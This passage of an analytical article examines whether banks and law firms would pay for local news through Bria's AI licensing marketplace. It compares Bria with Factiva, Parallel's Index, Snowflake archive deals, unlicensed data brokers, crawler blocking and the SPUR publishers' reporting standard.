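Some of the best-known news organisations were selling to the same kind of customer before Bria. The Economist opened an API in August 2025 to corporate clients that run private language models, according to *Economist, FT and Dow Jones licensing content for private LLMs* (Roush, 2025). The Publisher Newsletter reported that Jon Slade, chief executive of the Financial Times, described similar "machine-reading licences" that supply corporate customers with archive articles and metadata. Slade likes the business because the paper can control how customers use its work. Matt Rogerson, the paper's policy lead, told Digiday that a growing number of companies were buying licences for AI summaries because they wanted accurate material from brands they trusted.

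The Associated Press spent nine to twelve months making tens of millions of text, video, photo and audio items readable by AI systems, according to Digiday's *AP makes its archive AI-ready to tap the enterprise RAG boom*. It sells text on the marketplace run by Snowflake, whose software many businesses use to store and analyse their data. Companies buy access to publishers' articles there for AI tools that also search the companies' own records. The USA Today Network, which includes many local papers, sells there too. Reuters joined in August 2026 with an archive in five languages that goes back to 1987, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *Reuters opens 39 years of news archives to AI buyers on Snowflake*.

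These sales can reach six figures. Digiday's *Publishers quietly cut ‘six-figure’ deals via Snowflake’s AI licensing platform* describes the income as new and welcome but unlikely to make up for the readers that publishers are losing to AI. At Bria, a publisher with 0.5% of the credit would earn $100,000 a year only if the company's revenue from licensed content reached $40 million.

So companies do pay for news to use in their AI systems, at least when it comes from a famous name with a deep archive. These deals don't show whether companies would also pay for the Ohio weekly. A bank that wants news about the markets and Cleveland might buy both Reuters and the weekly, but if it has to choose, Reuters will cover more of what its staff ask about.

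### What Bria competes with

Factiva is probably Bria's most direct rival among the established databases. It has agreements with about 30,000 news publishers, and many banks and law firms already subscribe. Bria would have fewer than a tenth as many publishers even if every Alliance member joined. This comparison somewhat overstates Factiva's lead, since only some of its publishers have agreed to AI uses. Bria may also carry small papers that Factiva lacks.

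Web search services for AI are newer. They find and fetch web pages for other companies' AI systems. Parag Agrawal, Twitter's former chief executive, founded one of them, Parallel Web Systems. Fortune (2026) reported that its customers include Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and the software company Notion. In April 2026 Parallel raised $100 million, more than Bria has raised in total.

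A month later Parallel launched Index, which closely resembles what Bria promises publishers. Index uses the Shapley value to estimate how much each source contributed to an agent's finished task, and pays accordingly. It also accounts for the task's value, so a source used for a large property deal should earn more than one used for a trivia question. Its launch partners included The Atlantic, PR Newswire and Fortune itself, which has an interest in the scheme's success. Index initially covers only agents that use Parallel's own tools. But Parallel named customers and publishers at launch, while Bria has yet to name either for its text product.

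Index could also be useful to publishers that don't intend to join. Parallel said site owners could enter their domain and see how its agents use their content. An Ohio weekly could check whether those agents were using its foreclosure stories before spending time on Bria's contract.

Data brokers such as Exa resell scraped articles without paying the publishers. The media analyst Matthew Scott Goldstein identified 21 such brokers and more than 70 companies that buy from them, in a study reported in Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*. The buyers included IBM, Salesforce, the consultancies BCG and PwC, the law firm Latham & Watkins, and Cohere, which Alliance members are suing over its use of their articles. One publishing executive complained in Digiday's *From ad tech tax to AI data brokers* that the brokers were taking "a 100% fee".

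Goldstein considers this good news for licensed marketplaces. He thinks buyers exist and have shown they will pay, so only an organised supply from publishers is missing. Toshit Panigrahi, who runs TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots, similarly told Digiday that Fortune 500 companies pay for content but don't pay the publishers.

Their evidence shows that companies want cheap, easily searched text, but not that they would pay extra for permission. Goldstein's list even includes a large law firm, which suggests that some buyers who understand copyright well aren't yet worried enough to avoid unlicensed suppliers. Goldstein also cited an estimate that the scraping industry is worth $1 billion, but news may be a small part of that, because scrapers also collect prices, job adverts and much else.

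Finally, a bank can let its assistant read free news sites. For a national story, the bank misses almost nothing this way, because dozens of sites will have it. The media writer Brian Morrissey, whom Pachal cites, thinks this is why AI companies have mostly been reluctant to pay. An AI system needs only one enchilada recipe, so even the best one is worth very little. The argument is much weaker for a county planning vote that only one paper covered, if that paper's story isn't free online.

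### Does blocking crawlers work?

Bria has little to sell if its customers can take the same articles from publishers' websites. In its overview for Alliance members, Bria cites a finding by the marketing software company BuzzStream, reported in Press Gazette in January 2026, that 79% of the world's biggest news websites were blocking AI bots. The figure covers only big sites, which have technical staff, so it doesn't show how many small papers block the bots.

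A robots.txt file is only a request that crawlers stay away, and TollBit found that about 30% of AI bots' scrapes ignored one. An anonymous publishing executive was too harsh in telling Digiday that the file was "as useful as a chocolate teapot", because TollBit's figure leaves out any crawler that obeyed the file and left. But the file works only on companies that choose to respect it, and those are also the ones most likely to buy a licence.

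Publishers can get stronger protection from companies such as Cloudflare, Akamai and Fastly, which deliver web pages on their behalf and can refuse requests from suspected bots. People Inc. now blocks every bot it hasn't approved, and The Atlantic admits bots only from companies it has a deal with. Scrapers respond by disguising their bots as human visitors. Most publishers rely on a single detection tool, while AI companies can choose among dozens of scraping services. According to Pachal, the security firm DataDome reported in September 2026 that scraping had risen by 185% in a year. DataDome sells protection against bots, so it benefits from alarming figures, but TollBit and Akamai also reported steep growth during 2025.

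Blocking also doesn't remove existing copies. In April 2026 the Alliance wrote to Common Crawl, a non-profit whose web archive AI companies use for training, on behalf of 20 publishers including CNN, NBC and USA Today. The Alliance asked Common Crawl to respect the publishers' requests to remove material collected from dozens of websites, according to Bloomberg Law's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

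Old copies of articles are a smaller problem for Bria than for publishers who want to sell training rights, because a loan officer who needs to know about a foreclosure in October won't find it in a copy made in April. For current news, publishers need to block bots only while a story is fresh, and imperfect blocking may be enough if it makes unlicensed copies late or unreliable. Akamai's figures suggest that AI bots still visit media sites less to answer live questions than to gather training text. In the second half of 2025, fetching pages to answer a live question made up 24% of AI bot activity on those sites, and gathering training text made up 63%.

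### Why a bank or law firm might still pay

A company that already has Factiva, a web search service and the free web might still buy from Bria for legal protection, whose value will depend on pending court rulings. It might also want paywalled stories and old articles that publishers have taken off their sites. For example, a lawyer tracing how a lender described its loans before the financial crisis could find a trade magazine's 2009 archive very useful, but crawlers can't fetch it if it isn't online.

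A regulated company's best reason to buy may be Bria's log, which it could use to trace an answer to its sources. A bank can also record the pages that a search service fetched, but those pages may change or disappear, and the bank may not have the right to keep copies. Bria's log would be a real advantage only if Bria also offered stable access to the article text, and it hasn't said whether it will.

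The collection won't help customers if it is too small. The United States has about 3,100 counties. If 200 local papers joined and each covered a different county, a search about a randomly chosen county would turn up a local source about one time in 16. A bank that got nothing the other 15 times would soon tell its assistant to search somewhere else first. Publishers earn nothing until there are customers, so each side has a reason to wait for the other.

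Bria could get round this by starting with a narrow subject. Ten business papers in Ohio might give a regional bank reasonable coverage of its own market, even though they would be useless to a bank in Texas. Trade magazines for one industry would work the same way. A design partner is well suited to this trial because it can tell Bria which publishers its staff need. If Bria signed up members in the order they applied, it would take much longer to build a collection that companies want.

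### Would more deals like this help?

The consultant Matt Prohaska welcomed the deal as a way to get technology companies' attention and thought it would also help educate publishers about licensing. A publisher that has only sold subscriptions and advertising may learn a lot from reading one AI contract, even if it doesn't sign.

*A Media Operator*, a newsletter about the media business, called the agreement a significant win for small publishers but argued that it would become meaningful only alongside similar deals with many more companies, Magazine Manager reported in July. "No one platform is going to drive meaningful revenue," the newsletter wrote. For example, a publisher that earned $2,500 a year from each of ten schemes would have a noticeable $25,000. But the schemes would compete for many of the same customers, so the tenth would probably add less than the first, and each would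 have its own contract, reports and method of counting.

Pachal objects that buyers set the price, and more deals wouldn't necessarily change that. If ten networks offer the same Ohio weekly, a bank can choose the cheapest. The weekly could protect itself somewhat by putting its stories in only two or three networks and blocking everyone else, but it would give up whatever the other networks might have paid. Non-exclusive licences make it easy for publishers to join every network, but doing so makes their work less scarce.

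Brookings is more optimistic about publishers' bargaining power, because AI systems will get worse without a continuous supply of reliable reporting. That argument holds for publishers as a group but not for a single small paper. Brookings also found in June 2026 that local newspapers, regional broadcasters and specialist outlets were "effectively absent" from the AI licensing market. The Bria programme is an attempt to bring them in, but it is impossible to tell whether it has worked without a list of participants.

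Brookings also warns that most licensing start-ups depend on venture capital and could be bought by the technology companies they are supposed to protect publishers from. Bria has taken venture capital too. A newspaper might join because it prefers Bria to Google, and Google might later buy Bria. Before signing, the newspaper should check whether the contract would pass automatically to a new owner and whether it could then leave.

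### SPUR's attempt at a common standard

Large publishers have been trying to improve their position by agreeing on terms with each other before they negotiate. The BBC and its fellow British founders announced the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition (SPUR) in February 2026. David Buttle, the consultant who described publishers as fragmented, is now a project lead there. Almost 20 publishers had joined by early June, when Tobitt (2026) called the coalition a "Nato for news" in *AI licensing coalition SPUR in huge expansion*.

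More than 40 others joined the publisher AI coalition SPUR in October, including The New York Times, The Atlantic and The Economist, according to Tobitt's *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (2026). Rebecca Grossman-Cohen, a Times executive, said it wanted standards that were "not unilaterally set by tech platforms". Press Gazette, which published the article, joined as an associate member.

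SPUR's main product so far is a draft standard for reporting how AI companies use articles, which it published for comment in June. Tobitt (2026) explains in *SPUR publishes ‘common language’ for tracking AI use of publisher content* that publishers could write the standard into their licensing deals. Digiday's *WTF is SPUR’s publisher-run Content Telemetry Framework?* describes the standard's aim as tracking an AI system's access to an article at every step.

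This would help publishers that join several schemes. Suppose Bria tells the Ohio weekly that AI systems used its stories 400 times in a month, ProRata reports 900 uses and Google reports 50. The weekly can't tell which pays best per use if one company counts every passage it fetches, another counts citations, and the third counts only answers it thinks the story contributed to significantly. With shared definitions, the weekly could compare the schemes and drop the worst. The Alliance could also use the definitions to check whether Bria's half-share was a good deal for its members.

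A common report wouldn't set a price or force anyone to pay, and SPUR describes its standards only as recommendations. The coalition plans to consult AI developers because a reporting standard only works if the companies that hold the data agree to supply it. Bria already promises publishers reports on their citations, so adopting SPUR's definitions would be easier for it than for a company that reports nothing, though it doesn't appear to have announced plans to do so. The large AI companies are more likely to agree when a publisher they want to keep makes reporting a condition of renewal, as the Times could with its Amazon contract.
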